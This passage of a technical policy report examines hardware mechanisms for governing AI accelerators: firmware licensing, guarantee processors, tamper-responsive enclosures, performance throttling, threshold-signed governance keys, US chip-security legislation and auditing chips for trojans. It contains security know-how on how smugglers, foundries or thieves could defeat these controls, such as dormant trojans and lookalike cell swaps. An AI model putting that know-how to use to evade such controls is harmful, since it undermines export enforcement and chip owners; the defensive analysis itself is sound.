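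The network card is the cheapest place to put the guard, and a data centre could replace the card without buying a new accelerator. But a guard there might not stop work that stays inside one server. The enclosure would have to close off every other route to the accelerator to control that work too.

FlexHEG can control permission to run through firmware updates. The guarantee processor might require a new signed update every three months and block the accelerator if none arrived. Each update would need signatures from a set number of authorised parties, so the governance key is a list of public keys and a rule for how many must sign. Petrie and Aarne would let an update change that list. This makes it possible to replace a lost or stolen key without new hardware, but the current signers could also use it to give themselves more control.

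To reassure owners, Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could always return to an approved basic version of the firmware, which might limit only the size of a cluster. An owner in a dispute with the signers could then keep using the chips under that limit, but so could a smuggler, which weakens the off-switch.

Provisioning a guarantee processor is more complicated than provisioning a licence check on the accelerator itself. The processor needs its own identity key and the signers' public keys. If it is a separate chip, someone could also divert accelerators before an assembler attached the processors. Petrie and colleagues note that pairing the two chips cryptographically would prevent this, because the accelerator would not work without its own guarantee processor. For example, each accelerator could store its guarantee processor's public key and require a signed nonce at every start.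 Pairing would probably take place at board assembly, where a contractor could pair surplus accelerators with its own processors unless pairing also required the maker's signature.

Building the guarantee processor into the accelerator's die avoids pairing, but outsiders could audit a small open-source chip more easily than a block inside a proprietary accelerator. Ansari notes that FlexHEG's designers recommend basing the processor on OpenTitan or Caliptra, so the provisioning methods for those designs could apply to it too.

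The enclosure has to detect an intruder and disable the accelerator before the intruder can disable the guarantee processor. One method surrounds the chips with a conducting mesh and monitors its electrical properties. If the mesh breaks, the guarantee processor erases its keys and blows many fuses in the accelerator. A battery keeps the sensors working when the main power is off.

An enclosure could also act as a PUF, with a key that depends on the electrical properties of its walls, so opening it would destroy the key. The key could not be created until an assembler had sealed the enclosure, so the maker would have to certify it late in the supply chain. Petrie and Aarne identify a weakness in using the key to encrypt firmware that the accelerator needs. If the firmware is the same for every chip, a thief or a dishonest employee need only leak it once.

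Accelerators also produce far more heat than the small security processors that such enclosures usually protect. Petrie and colleagues calculate that a 700-watt chip behind two centimetres of copper would be 42 °C hotter than the outside of the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne report that NVIDIA's B200 uses 1,200 watts, and at that power a chip of the same size as the 700-watt one would be 73 °C hotter. Liquid cooling could carry the heat out, but the designers would have to protect the pipe openings.

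### Stopping the chip or slowing it down

When a licence expires, Petrie's designs halt the chip. RAND's version of offline licensing, as Ansari describes it, instead reduces the chip to 1 per cent of its normal performance. At that speed, the 2,400 smuggled accelerators in the Malaysian case could have done only the work of 24 at full speed.

Slowing the chip instead of stopping it would let the owner save work, diagnose faults and load a new licence without special recovery software. A mistake by the issuer would also do less damage. These benefits are smaller in a large training run, where thousands of chips exchange results at each step and one very slow chip can hold up the rest.

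The size of the reduction matters. Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, test ways to slow a chip by restricting its memory system. They have a different purpose in mind, which is to limit an AI model that may be behaving dangerously, so they want several levels of restriction instead of an off-switch. They simulated language models on an NVIDIA A100, an older accelerator. The losses below are for the strongest setting of each method, when the chip reads a user's prompt and when it generates an answer:

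| Method | How it slows the chip | Loss when reading a prompt | Loss when generating an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller cache | Keeps new data out of part of the L2 cache, a fast memory that the whole chip shares | 80% | 3% |
| Slower cache | Delays each request to the L2 cache | 3% | 80% |
| Lower cache bandwidth | Limits how often the L2 cache can send data | 66% | 19% |
| Fewer local memory ports | Lets each core reach fewer sections of its local memory at once | 63% | 17% |

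No single method slows both kinds of work by much more than half, so a licence lock would need to combine methods. Even slowing smuggled chips by 80 per cent would not be enough by itself to deter smuggling. The methods are better suited to temporarily restricting an honest owner. They slowed most of the scientific and graphics programs in the test far less than the language models, whereas turning off some of the chip's cores slowed nearly everything.

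The circuits need little hardware. Each method uses at most about 10,000 one-bit storage cells, and the local-memory method uses none. The settings change in one clock cycle, and performance settles within 5,000 to 80,000 cycles. At the A100's clock speed of 1.41 GHz, the longest delay is about 57 microseconds, although Ma and colleagues report it as 50 milliseconds.

Their simulations covered running trained models, not training them. They also assume an attacker cannot alter the chip's circuits, and they leave the cryptographic check that triggers the slowdown to earlier work such as Petrie's. If one control signal set the speed of the whole chip, an owner with the right tools could cut or override it. A governance scheme using these methods should therefore spread control across many security blocks.

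### What exists so far

| Design | Status |
|---|---|
| Secure boot, rollback protection and device identity | On sale in the H100 |
| Signed licences that unlock processor features | Sold by Intel for some Xeon processors as Intel On Demand |
| Firmware licensing for accelerators | Paper design |
| Embedded security blocks | Paper design |
| FlexHEG guarantee processor | Early prototypes |
| Tamper-responsive enclosures | On sale for small cryptographic processors, but not adapted to accelerators in the published proposals |
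| Memory-based throttling | Simulation |

In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues described work on a FlexHEG prototype made from standard components. They planned to keep its cost below $5,000, mostly for the AI processor, and did not intend it to meet all their security requirements. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne could cite a prototype that took detailed power measurements. Such measurements can help check what an accelerator is doing, but they do not show that the prototype could reliably stop the accelerator.

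For enclosures, Petrie and Aarne found four products with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US government security standard for cryptographic equipment. IBM and Private Machines sell them. Researchers have not publicly broken these products, though they did break an older IBM one. Petrie and Aarne expect that a national government could probably defeat even the best current enclosures.

In April 2026, Ansari judged that embedded off-switches and FlexHEG needed further research and development. He thought licensing built on existing commercial security features could be ready sooner, but not as a defense against a government with physical access to the chips.

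New hardware would also take years to have much effect. Petrie and Aarne estimate that makers would need one to four years to add a guarantee processor to all leading accelerator designs, and that older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for the most advanced AI development. If makers started at the end of 2026, that point would come between 2030 and 2034. Until then, a firmware update is the only one of these designs that could add a licence check to accelerators already in use without new hardware.

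## Deciding who holds the governance key

When chips need a signed licence to operate, the holder of the governance key can let a smuggled chip run by signing a licence for it, or stop a legitimate chip by not renewing its licence.

### The candidates

The manufacturer is technically the easiest choice. It already signs the firmware, keeps the registry of identity keys and knows who bought each chip. If the licence check is in firmware, holding the governance key adds little to the manufacturer's power, because it could already remove the check with an update. But the manufacturer earns money on every chip it sells, including those that go to smugglers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of a US anti-smuggling bill, quotes the White House official David Sacks as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" because smuggling is profitable.

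The exporting government decides who may receive the chips, so it could apply the same rules to licences. In the United States this would probably fall to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security enforces export controls. Buyers would be exposed to changes in export policy, which can happen for reasons unrelated to anything they did. The Standard reports that on 17 November 2026 the department announced limits on sending advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and other countries in the region.

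A buyer would usually prefer that its own government hold the governance key, because that government answers to local courts and would be reluctant to shut down local hospitals over a foreign dispute. The exporter may doubt that this government would refuse a licence to its own army or to a domestic company with smuggled chips. The interests of the exporter and the buyer's government sometimes coincide. For example, Malaysia's trade minister urged NVIDIA to disclose which companies buy its chips, to help prevent illegal re-exports, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*.

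An international body holding the governance key could apply one published rule to chips from every maker. This would suit governments that had agreed to limit AI development but did not trust each other to enforce the limit. They would first have to create the body, give it secure sites and agree on the grounds for refusing a licence.

### Signing with two of three keys

These parties can also share control. Suppose the maker, the Commerce Department and the buyer's government each have a signing key, and a chip accepts a licence only if at least two of them have signed it. The simplest method is to store all three public keys in the chip and have it count the valid signatures. The chip must count only one signature per key, or one party could approve a licence alone by signing it twice.

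Threshold signing achieves the same result with one public key and one signature. The matching private key exists only as shares. In a toy version, the private key is 42 and each share is a point on a straight line that starts at 42 and rises by 17 at each step:

share = 42 + 17 × holder number

| Holder | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | 1 | 59 |
| Commerce Department | 2 | 76 |
| Buyer's government | 3 | 93 |

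Two points determine a line, so any two holders can find where it starts. The maker and the Commerce Department would calculate 2 × 59 − 76 = 42. One holder alone learns nothing useful, because a line through a single point could start anywhere. (Real schemes keep only remainders after division by a large prime number, so that a single share reveals nothing at all about the key.)

If the holders combined their shares on one computer, that computer could keep the private key. Instead, each holder uses its share to make part of a signature. In a method called BLS, the signature is the private key multiplied by a value calculated from the message. If that value is 5:

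maker's part = 59 × 5 = 295

Commerce Department's part = 76 × 5 = 380

signature = 2 × 295 − 380 = 210 = 42 × 5

Nobody has had to calculate the full key, 42. In this example anyone could recover it by dividing 210 by 5, but in real BLS the message becomes a point on an elliptic curve, and nobody knows a practical way to reverse the multiplication. BLS signatures take more circuitry to check than ordinary elliptic-curve signatures. Other methods have threshold versions whose signatures an ordinary checker accepts, but the key holders must exchange more messages to produce them.

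Separate signatures show an auditor who approved each licence, whereas with threshold signing the holders need to keep their own logs. But holders who use threshold signing can replace their shares without changing anything in the chip. For example, a new line that starts at 42 but rises by 9 gives the shares 51, 60 and 69. The maker's old share no longer works with the Commerce Department's new one, because 2 × 59 − 60 is 58, not 42. Two holders who kept their old shares could still sign together, so the replacement protects the key only if at least two of the three holders delete theirs.

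A two-of-three rule lets the maker and the buyer's government outvote the exporter. If the exporter won't accept that, the parties could create four shares, require three and give the exporter two. The exporter could then sign with either of the others, but they could not sign without it, so it could stop every chip on its own by refusing to sign.

### What a higher threshold costs

Suppose that each holder has a 2 per cent chance each year of losing control of its share to a thief or a dishonest employee. Suppose also that on any given day it has a 5 per cent chance of being unable or unwilling to sign. If these events are independent, the invented figures give:

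| Signatures needed | Chance in a year that thieves can sign licences | Chance that a renewal fails on a given day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2% | 5% |
| 1 of 3 | 5.9% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.12% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0008% | 14% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.12% |

Requiring all three of three holders to sign, instead of two, makes theft about 150 times less likely to succeed but a failed renewal about 20 times more likely. Requiring three of five reduces both risks compared with two of three, as long as the holders are independent. Allied governments might all stop signing in the same crisis, and five holders that bought the same model of HSM could lose their shares through one flaw.

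Deliberate refusal matters more than these averages suggest. Under a two-of-three rule, any two holders can stop all the chips by withholding their signatures, and under a three-of-three rule a single holder can do so. A higher threshold therefore makes it harder to license a smuggled chip, but it also makes it easier to shut down an honest owner's chips.

A designer could reverse this by letting chips run until they receive a signed order to stop. A high threshold would then protect owners, and a lost key would leave the chips running. But a smuggler could block the order by disconnecting the chip from the internet, so a scheme meant to stop smuggled chips needs permission that expires.

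### Creating, backing up and replacing the keys

The holders create their shares in a key ceremony, a scripted procedure with witnesses. For a two-of-three key it might go like this:

1. Each holder brings an HSM that it bought and inspected itself to a room with no network connection. Witnesses check the software on each one against a published hash.
2. Each HSM chooses a random line and sends every other HSM one point on it. Each then adds up the points it has, including one from its own line. The totals are shares of a new private key that no device has ever calculated.
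3. The HSMs calculate the public key, and each holder records its hash.
4. Each of the three possible pairs signs a test licence, and a sample chip checks it.
5. The holders make their backups, take their HSMs home and publish the hash separately.

The test in step 4 has to come before the factory writes the public key into any chips, because a mistake in the ceremony could leave those chips with a key that nobody can sign for. Auditors can later compare the published hashes with the hash in a finished chip.

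If an HSM has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year, an equally reliable, independent backup reduces the chance of losing the key share to about 0.01 per cent. But the backup can also be stolen. A holder can encrypt the backup and divide the encryption key among several employees, but should never leave the backup with another holder, who would then have two shares and could sign alone.

If one of the three holders loses its share completely, the other two can create a new set of shares for the same public key. They should do so immediately, because after a second loss nobody could renew a licence, and every chip would stop when its running time ran out. If the licence check is in firmware, the maker might be able to rescue the chips with an update, but only by using the power over the check that the other holders wanted to limit.

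Using a separate key for each batch of chips limits the harm from a leak, unless the holders keep all the keys in the same HSMs and a thief gains control of those HSMs. Batches could also have different key holders, with one group for chips sold in Europe and another for chips sold in Southeast Asia. A chip resold across regions would still need licences from its original holders, so the scheme would need a way to transfer control of the chip to the new region's holders.

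Rotation means replacing a key on a schedule or after a theft. With an offline root key and working licence keys, the root key's holders certify a second working key, and the chips accept both working keys for, say, 60 days. A licence signed with the new key then carries an instruction to reject the old one. A smuggled chip would never receive that licence, so a thief who had stolen the old key could keep the chip running indefinitely.

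To prevent this, each certificate from the root key could cover only a limited running time, such as 400 days, which the chip counts in memory that the owner can't reset. The stolen key would stop working on the smuggled chip once the chip had run for that long. Honest owners would receive a new certificate with one of their regular licences. The root key can have a higher threshold than the working keys, because its holders need it only about once a year and a week's delay would do little harm.

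### Licences for emergencies

Renewing early is the easiest way to survive a short outage. If each licence adds 60 days and owners renew when 30 days remain, the key holders could be unable to issue licences for almost a month before any chip stopped. But a chip diverted just after renewal could run for 90 days. The chip must also keep its unused licence time through a power cut, which it does not do in Petrie's firmware design.

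To cover longer failures, the chip could store the public half of a separate emergency key and accept up to three emergency licences of seven days each. An ordinary licence would reset the count. The emergency licences would give a hospital three weeks to move its work elsewhere or go to court. The buyer's government could hold the emergency key by itself, because misusing it would give each smuggled chip only 21 extra days. The chip should check these licences with a counter, so that a data centre can store them in advance.

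Neither measure resolves a political deadlock that lasts for months. The holders need to agree in advance whether the chips will stop, slow down or keep running during such a deadlock, and the maker has to build that behavior into the chips before selling them.

### What US law covers so far

The Chip Security Act, the US measure closest to these proposals, concerns the location of exported chips, not whether they may run. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version on 26 March 2026. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) puts the cost at $12 million through 2031, if Congress provides the money.

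Eastland reported in Bloomberg on 4 December 2026 that the Act had won the last approval it needed for inclusion in the final annual defence bill. Eastland's unnamed sources described the changes to the Act as minimal. Congress had not yet released or passed the final bill, so the Act was not law.

Representative Bill Huizenga had offered a version for the House defence bill in June. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, sets these deadlines for the Commerce Department:

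| Time after enactment | What must or may happen |
|---|---|
| 210 days | The department tells Congress which mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | It publishes proposed regulations |
| One year | It issues the final rule and requires a mechanism for exported chips |
| Two years | It reports on possible improvements |
| Up to two years after that assessment | It may require those improvements |

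If the Act became law in December 2026 with these deadlines, exporters could have until December 2027 to comply. The original bill allowed only 180 days (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The March version also required the department to make companies report chips whose location they could not confirm, but the June version only permits such a rule. The department could waive the requirements if it found that they put too great a burden on US competitiveness, that they harmed national security, and that its other export powers could not solve the problem.

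Companies could comply through periodic audits, through attestations from a trusted company that it still controls its chips, or through location checks by a trusted server. Rehman points out that periodic audits need not be a surprise, so an owner might have time to hide evidence.

In a location check, the server sends a nonce to the chip and measures how long the signed reply takes. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a round trip of 0.8 milliseconds or less puts the chip within 80 kilometres (50 miles) of the server. The owner can delay the reply but cannot speed it up. But someone with a copy of the chip's identity key could answer from the approved site after the chip had left, so a location law also depends on keeping that key secret in the factory.

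Under Huizenga's amendment, nothing in the section directs the department to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's function, such as a kill switch. This is weaker than the Action Fund's claim that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. A maker could still build one voluntarily, and another clause leaves the department's other export powers intact. The amendment also does not direct the department to require hardware changes for location checks, or to apply the rules to a foundry that did not design the chip.

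Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, wants to go further. In 2025 he planned a bill to track chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. Infobae reported in November 2026 that he would introduce a proposal the following year to require licences for operating advanced processors. Each processor would verify its licence before connecting. This outline does not specify who would sign the licences.

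NVIDIA has introduced its own location requirement. In early November, cloud providers in Southeast Asia reportedly had to enrol in its Fleet Intelligence service to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November, NVIDIA extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States. Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs* quotes NVIDIA as saying the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for US government audits. It covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

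The customer installs the software, which cannot disable a processor. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, judged the earlier voluntary version unlikely to stop smuggling because operators could decline to use it. The new requirement removes that choice for some operators, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that NVIDIA has not disclosed any penalties for refusing. A smuggler would not install the software, so it mainly serves to show that a chip has disappeared from an honest provider's records.

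### The dispute over kill switches

Licensing would give US officials a way to turn off chips that reach China, which location checks do not. The Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5–7 billion, to China in 2024. With licensing, those chips would stop working without anyone having to find them. An exporter might also allow sales to countries that it would otherwise consider too risky. The Action Fund makes that argument for location checks, and it applies more strongly to licences, although the group opposes kill switches. These benefits depend on a licence check that can resist an owner with physical access, and licensing designs for accelerators have yet to demonstrate this.

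NVIDIA opposes kill switches in chips altogether. In the post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber argues that they create single points of failure and would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He notes that NVIDIA's processors run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars. He thinks good security uses several layers of protection so that no one weakness can shut a system down. Export Compliance Daily covered the post in August 2025 in *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*.

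Threshold signing solves part of this problem, because a thief would need several shares, and even a complete governance key would only let the thief grant licences, not withdraw them. To shut chips down, an attacker would have to block renewals for longer than the reserve lasted, or find a bug in the licence check. The bug is the more serious problem, because every chip of one model would have the same check, however many parties shared the key. Requiring licences only for data-centre chips, as Huizenga's amendment does for location checks, would spare game consoles and most medical scanners, but not a hospital service that runs in the cloud.

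Reber also compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. He accepts optional features that users control, such as finding a lost phone. Makers can publish the design of a licence check, but they cannot make the check optional without defeating its purpose.

His historical example is the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US government encryption device that let officials obtain the keys to private communications. Researchers found flaws in it, and the government abandoned it. The Action Fund replies that location checks don't give anyone access to data. A licence check need not either, since it only has to send out an identifier and a nonce. Clipper is still a warning against putting a central control into chips before outside researchers have examined it.

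The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes NVIDIA, objected in March 2026 that the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says that NVIDIA's representatives privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. The Action Fund adds that prototypes already work on the H100, and that waiting for proof on a global scale would be circular, because only deployment could provide it.

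The spread of Fleet Intelligence has weakened the association's objection to location checks. The objection to mandatory licences remains strong because accelerator licensing has been designed but not built. A government could test licensing first on chips in its own data centres, where a mistake would not cut off anyone else.

China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned NVIDIA about whether location features could give the United States backdoor access to secure systems. NVIDIA denies this, and TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that security specialists believe location checks can work without compromising the chip or its customers' data. Taipei Times (2025) reports that Michael Kratsios, a White House official, confirmed discussions about changing chips or their software to improve location tracking, but did not mention disabling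 the chips.

A governance key held in Washington would give China a much better reason to object, because China cannot tell by inspecting a chip whether the keyholder will keep renewing the chip's activation. For legal sales, the maker could offer permanent activation or give the buyer's government a share of the key. These options would not suit smuggled chips, because the scheme is meant to stop them.

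Some policy experts fear that a location requirement will lead to more intrusive controls. The Act's history partly supports this fear. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, the bill as introduced would have required the government to assess mechanisms that slow a chip or switch it off. The June version instead includes the clause on kill switches, but still calls for a study of ways to prevent "unauthorized use". Foster's plan would move further toward intrusive controls.

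Buyers outside the United States have a recent reason to worry about being cut off. NVIDIA reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia as US controls tightened. Data centres there could keep using the chips they already had. If those chips had needed monthly licences from the US government, the same policy could have shut them down too.

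A contract that lists the only grounds for refusing a licence renewal would reassure buyers somewhat, but a government can override a contract. A key split among the exporter, the maker and the buyer's government, with any two able to sign, protects buyers better because the maker and the buyer's government can renew licences over the exporter's objection. The exporter might refuse the arrangement for the same reason. The US government could also order an American maker not to sign, so a buyer that wants independence from the US government would need the third share to go to someone outside US jurisdiction, such as an international body, instead of to NVIDIA.

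## Checking that a provisioning scheme was carried out and limiting a breach

A buyer or regulator who relies on a chip's keys needs evidence that the factories followed the provisioning scheme. Because most of the records come from the companies being audited, the auditor has to compare records from companies with different owners, repeat the electronic tests on other equipment and take some chips apart.

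### What to ask for at each stage

| Stage | What the auditor should demand | What should stop shipment |
|---|---|---|
| Design hand-off | The designer's signed hash of the layout file, the foundry's hash of the file it used, and a log of changes | The hashes differ, or the log does not explain a change |
| Foundry | Records of masks and wafers, and dies that the auditor picks for imaging | A difference from the layout that nobody can explain |
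| Wafer test | A result for every die, and a sample of the scrapped dies | A scrapped die that still runs, or a missing wafer |
| Packaging | Counts of dies received, packaged and destroyed | Missing dies without scrap records |
| Personalisation | Signed logs from the HSM, a hash of the appliance's software and the list of certificates | A certificate for an unknown chip, or an unexplained second key for a known one |
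| Final check at another company | A signed nonce from every chip, its lifecycle state, its fuse locks and the hash of its governance public key | A wrong key or hash, an open test port or an unlocked fuse section |
| Data centre | Serial numbers, and a signed nonce from each installed chip | One identity that answers from two places (stop further deliveries to the site) |

The measures in the first row cost the least. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, recommend authenticated layout files, strict access controls and change logs as the baseline for all other measures, because these steps leave fewer opportunities for tampering.

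If a chip doesn't respond at the final check, it may simply be broken, so the auditor can reject it and carry on. A signature that doesn't match the chip's certificate is more serious, because someone may have certified an outside key. In that case, the auditor should hold the whole production run until the maker has reconciled its certificates with its chips.

If the chips need licences, the final check should also include some that they should refuse. The auditor can send each chip a valid licence, then the same licence again, a licence for another chip, one with an altered signature and one that grants too much time. If any chip accepts one of the last four, the shipment should not go ahead. These tests take seconds, so the auditor can run them on every chip.

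These tests also make it harder to alter a chip secretly. A trojan that makes the licence check always succeed would fail at once. To pass, it has to stay dormant until it receives a secret trigger, and recognising the trigger takes extra circuitry. Flashbots estimates that comparing a 64-bit value with a constant takes more than 100 logic gates.

The auditor can also draw values from each chip's random number generator and check their distribution. This would catch a strong bias but might miss a generator with too few possible outputs.

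### How many chips to take apart

Electronic tests leave a chip usable, but the most detailed imaging destroys it, so the auditor has to work from a sample. If a fraction *f* of the chips are altered and the auditor picks *n* at random from a large shipment, then:

chance of including at least one altered chip = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

With 1 per cent altered and 300 chips in the sample, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent.

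| Share of chips altered | Chance that 300 chips include one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | About 30,000 |

At an assumed price of $30,000 per accelerator, destroying 300 would cost $9 million and destroying 3,000 would cost $90 million. The auditor could save money by imaging bare dies before memory and packaging are added, but would then miss any die swapped later.

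The formula also holds only if the auditor picks each chip independently. A foundry that wanted to alter only some dies would probably use a second set of masks on a few wafers, so the altered dies would be grouped by wafer. Suppose 1 per cent of wafers are altered and each wafer holds 60 dies. Taking one die from each of 300 wafers gives a 95 per cent chance of including an altered die, but taking the same number of dies from five whole wafers gives only a 5 per cent chance. The auditor should choose the dies after fabrication, from as many wafers as possible, and should not let the foundry or test house choose them.

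Including an altered chip in the sample is not the same as detecting the alteration. If inspectors recognise an altered chip with probability *d*, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − *df*)^*n*

With 1 per cent altered, 300 chips and *d* = 0.5, the chance of detecting an alteration falls from 95 to 78 per cent. This is optimistic because it assumes that inspections succeed or fail independently. If the method cannot show a particular alteration, it will miss it in every chip, however large the sample. If the foundry altered the main masks, every chip is altered, so even a sample of one will include the alteration, and detection depends on whether the inspectors can see it.

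### What destructive imaging finds

Inspectors remove the packaging, then grind and etch the die down to the layers they want to see. A scanning electron microscope takes thousands of overlapping pictures. Software joins the pictures, lines them up with the layout file, and compares the two one standard cell at a time. Standard cells are the ready-made circuits, such as an inverter or a one-bit memory, from which designers assemble most digital logic.

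The best-known public test of detecting chip manipulations is the 2023 study "Red Team vs. Blue Team". Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that a researcher had four chips manufactured from his own designs, then altered the design files so that they no longer matched the chips. This avoided having to build altered chips. His colleagues searched for the differences without knowing what or where they were. They found 37 of 40, including every change in the chips made with 90, 65 and 40-nanometre processes. The three they missed were at 28 nanometres. They also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells.

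In 24 of the 40 changes, one standard cell replaced another. Dorschel and colleagues tried a new method on these 24. It locates the vias, small vertical metal connections that show up as bright dots, and compares their positions with the average pattern for each cell type.

| Process | Replacements found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Replacements found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
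| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | Over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

Dorschel and colleagues claim fewer false alarms for three of the four processes, but these figures show an improvement for only two. The software mistook bright blemishes in the 65-nanometre pictures for vias.

The method found all 24, but that does not make it reliable against a careful attacker, because the 2023 team had not chosen replacements that looked like the originals. Dorschel and colleagues searched all four cell libraries for pairs that looked alike. Most of the closest matches had opposite functions, such as an inverter, which flips a signal, and a buffer, which passes it on unchanged. At 28 nanometres, five pairs had identical via patterns. They then designed, but did not manufacture, altered versions of Ibex, an open-source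 processor core. Two swaps at 28 nanometres, or three at 65, made the check on a program's privileges always succeed.

The designer can make any swap visible by avoiding every cell that has a lookalike. For the 28-nanometre design, excluding nine types of cell increased the area by only 0.013 per cent and power use by only 0.022 per cent. Accelerator designers could do the same, at least in the root of trust and the licence check.

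These results apply only partly to leading AI chips, which use much finer processes than 28 nanometres. Dorschel and colleagues expect lookalike cells to become more common as features shrink, although their evidence comes mainly from one 28-nanometre library. Dirt is also a bigger problem at small sizes. According to Ruhr University Bochum, one speck of dust on the 28-nanometre chip could hide a whole row of cells.

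The size of an accelerator is another obstacle. If half of the H100's 80 billion transistors are in standard cells of ten transistors each, the chip has four billion such cells. At the 2023 study's overall rate of one false alarm per 3,000 cells, inspectors would have to examine about 1.3 million cells by hand. At a minute each, this would take one person 11 years of full-time work. An auditor could image only the root of trust, but would then miss a change elsewhere that keeps the compute units switched on.

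The method also covers only some kinds of sabotage. A foundry could leave the visible layout unchanged but alter the doping, the impurities that determine how each transistor behaves. Some microscope techniques can reveal doping, but Dorschel and colleagues expect them to be costly and difficult to use across a whole die.

### Looking through the back of the chip

An auditor who destroys a chip to inspect it must infer the condition of the chips that customers will use. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) presents a way to inspect a chip without removing it from its circuit board. Silicon is transparent to infrared light at wavelengths of about 1,000 nanometres and longer. A lamp shines infrared light through the back of the chip, the lowest metal layers reflect it, and an ordinary digital camera with its infrared filter removed records the image.

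The wavelength limits the detail to about one micrometre, which is larger than a single gate in a modern process. *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, a later post on Huang's blog bunniestudios, describes an automated machine that scans a whole chip in minutes. The machine has a reasonable chance of counting the gates on a chip made in a 130-nanometre process, and on a 22-nanometre chip it can limit the size of any hidden addition to a couple of dozen one-bit storage cells.

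*On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (Huang, bunniestudios, 2026) concludes that infrared pictures of a 22-nanometre chip can rule out a hidden extra block of memory, but not a few dozen extra bytes added by someone who can customise the foundry's memory circuits. Those bytes could hold a secret key or the 32-byte hash of a second governance public key. The attacker would still need somewhere to hide the logic that used the key or hash.

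Huang therefore combines infrared pictures with scan tests, in which a tester loads bit patterns into the chip's storage cells and checks what the gates between them produce. A trojan could detect the test and output the expected answers, but it would need extra gates, and the pictures limit how many could be present. For the most advanced processes, Huang thinks designers would have to make the scan tests so demanding that a trojan would need hundreds of gates to fake the results.

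This combination conflicts with some of the protections in an accelerator. Scan tests need ports that a production chip keeps closed, so the auditor has to run them before the chip receives its secrets. Infrared inspection needs a bare, preferably polished, chip back, so it must also come before anyone fits a heat spreader or a tamper-proof enclosure. Huang expects the method to be most useful for separate security chips made with older processes. That favours putting the licence check in a separate guarantee processor, which could use a 22- or 28-nanometre process even if the accelerator beside it did not.

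### Checking the inspectors

An inspector can be bribed, or can save effort by passing chips without looking. Flashbots proposes these safeguards for non-destructive inspection:

1. The seller lists every chip in a public registry.
2. A random draw assigns each chip to an inspector, so the manufacturer can't send altered chips to a friendly one.
3. The inspectors publish signed results. A second inspector examines every chip that fails and a random sample of those that pass.
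4. The organisers slip in some chips that ought to fail, after committing in advance to which ones they are.
5. Another random draw assigns the chips to buyers, so the manufacturer can't aim an altered chip at a particular customer.

The fourth step also gives an estimate of *d* in the sampling formula. If inspectors catch 18 of 20 planted faults, *d* is about 0.9 for faults of that kind. Manufacturing altered accelerators for this purpose would be expensive, but the auditor could use the 2023 study's method and give inspectors a design file with secret changes.

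Destructive inspection is harder to check because the chip no longer exists afterwards and a microscope picture does not prove which chip it came from. An inspector could therefore frame a manufacturer with a false picture. To guard against this, two teams could separately inspect neighbouring dies from the same wafer. Both should find the same alteration if it came from the masks.

### One chip or every chip

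An attacker who spends $200,000 extracting a secret loses money if it unlocks only one $30,000 accelerator, but if it unlocks 2,400 smuggled accelerators, the extraction costs about $83 per accelerator.

| What the attacker obtains | What it exposes |
|---|---|
| One chip's identity key or symmetric licence key | That chip |
| A test house's file of device secrets | Every chip in the file |
| A certificate-signing key | No genuine chip directly, but the attacker can invent any number of false ones |
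| A master key for symmetric licences | Every chip whose key comes from it |
| A usable bug in the licence check | Every chip with that version, until it receives a fix |
| The governance signing key | Every chip that trusts it |

Separate keys keep a breach small only if each extraction remains expensive. If the first attack costs $200,000 but each repeat costs $500, extracting the keys from 2,400 chips costs about $580 per chip. The maker should therefore ask outside testers how long a second extraction takes, as well as whether the first succeeds.

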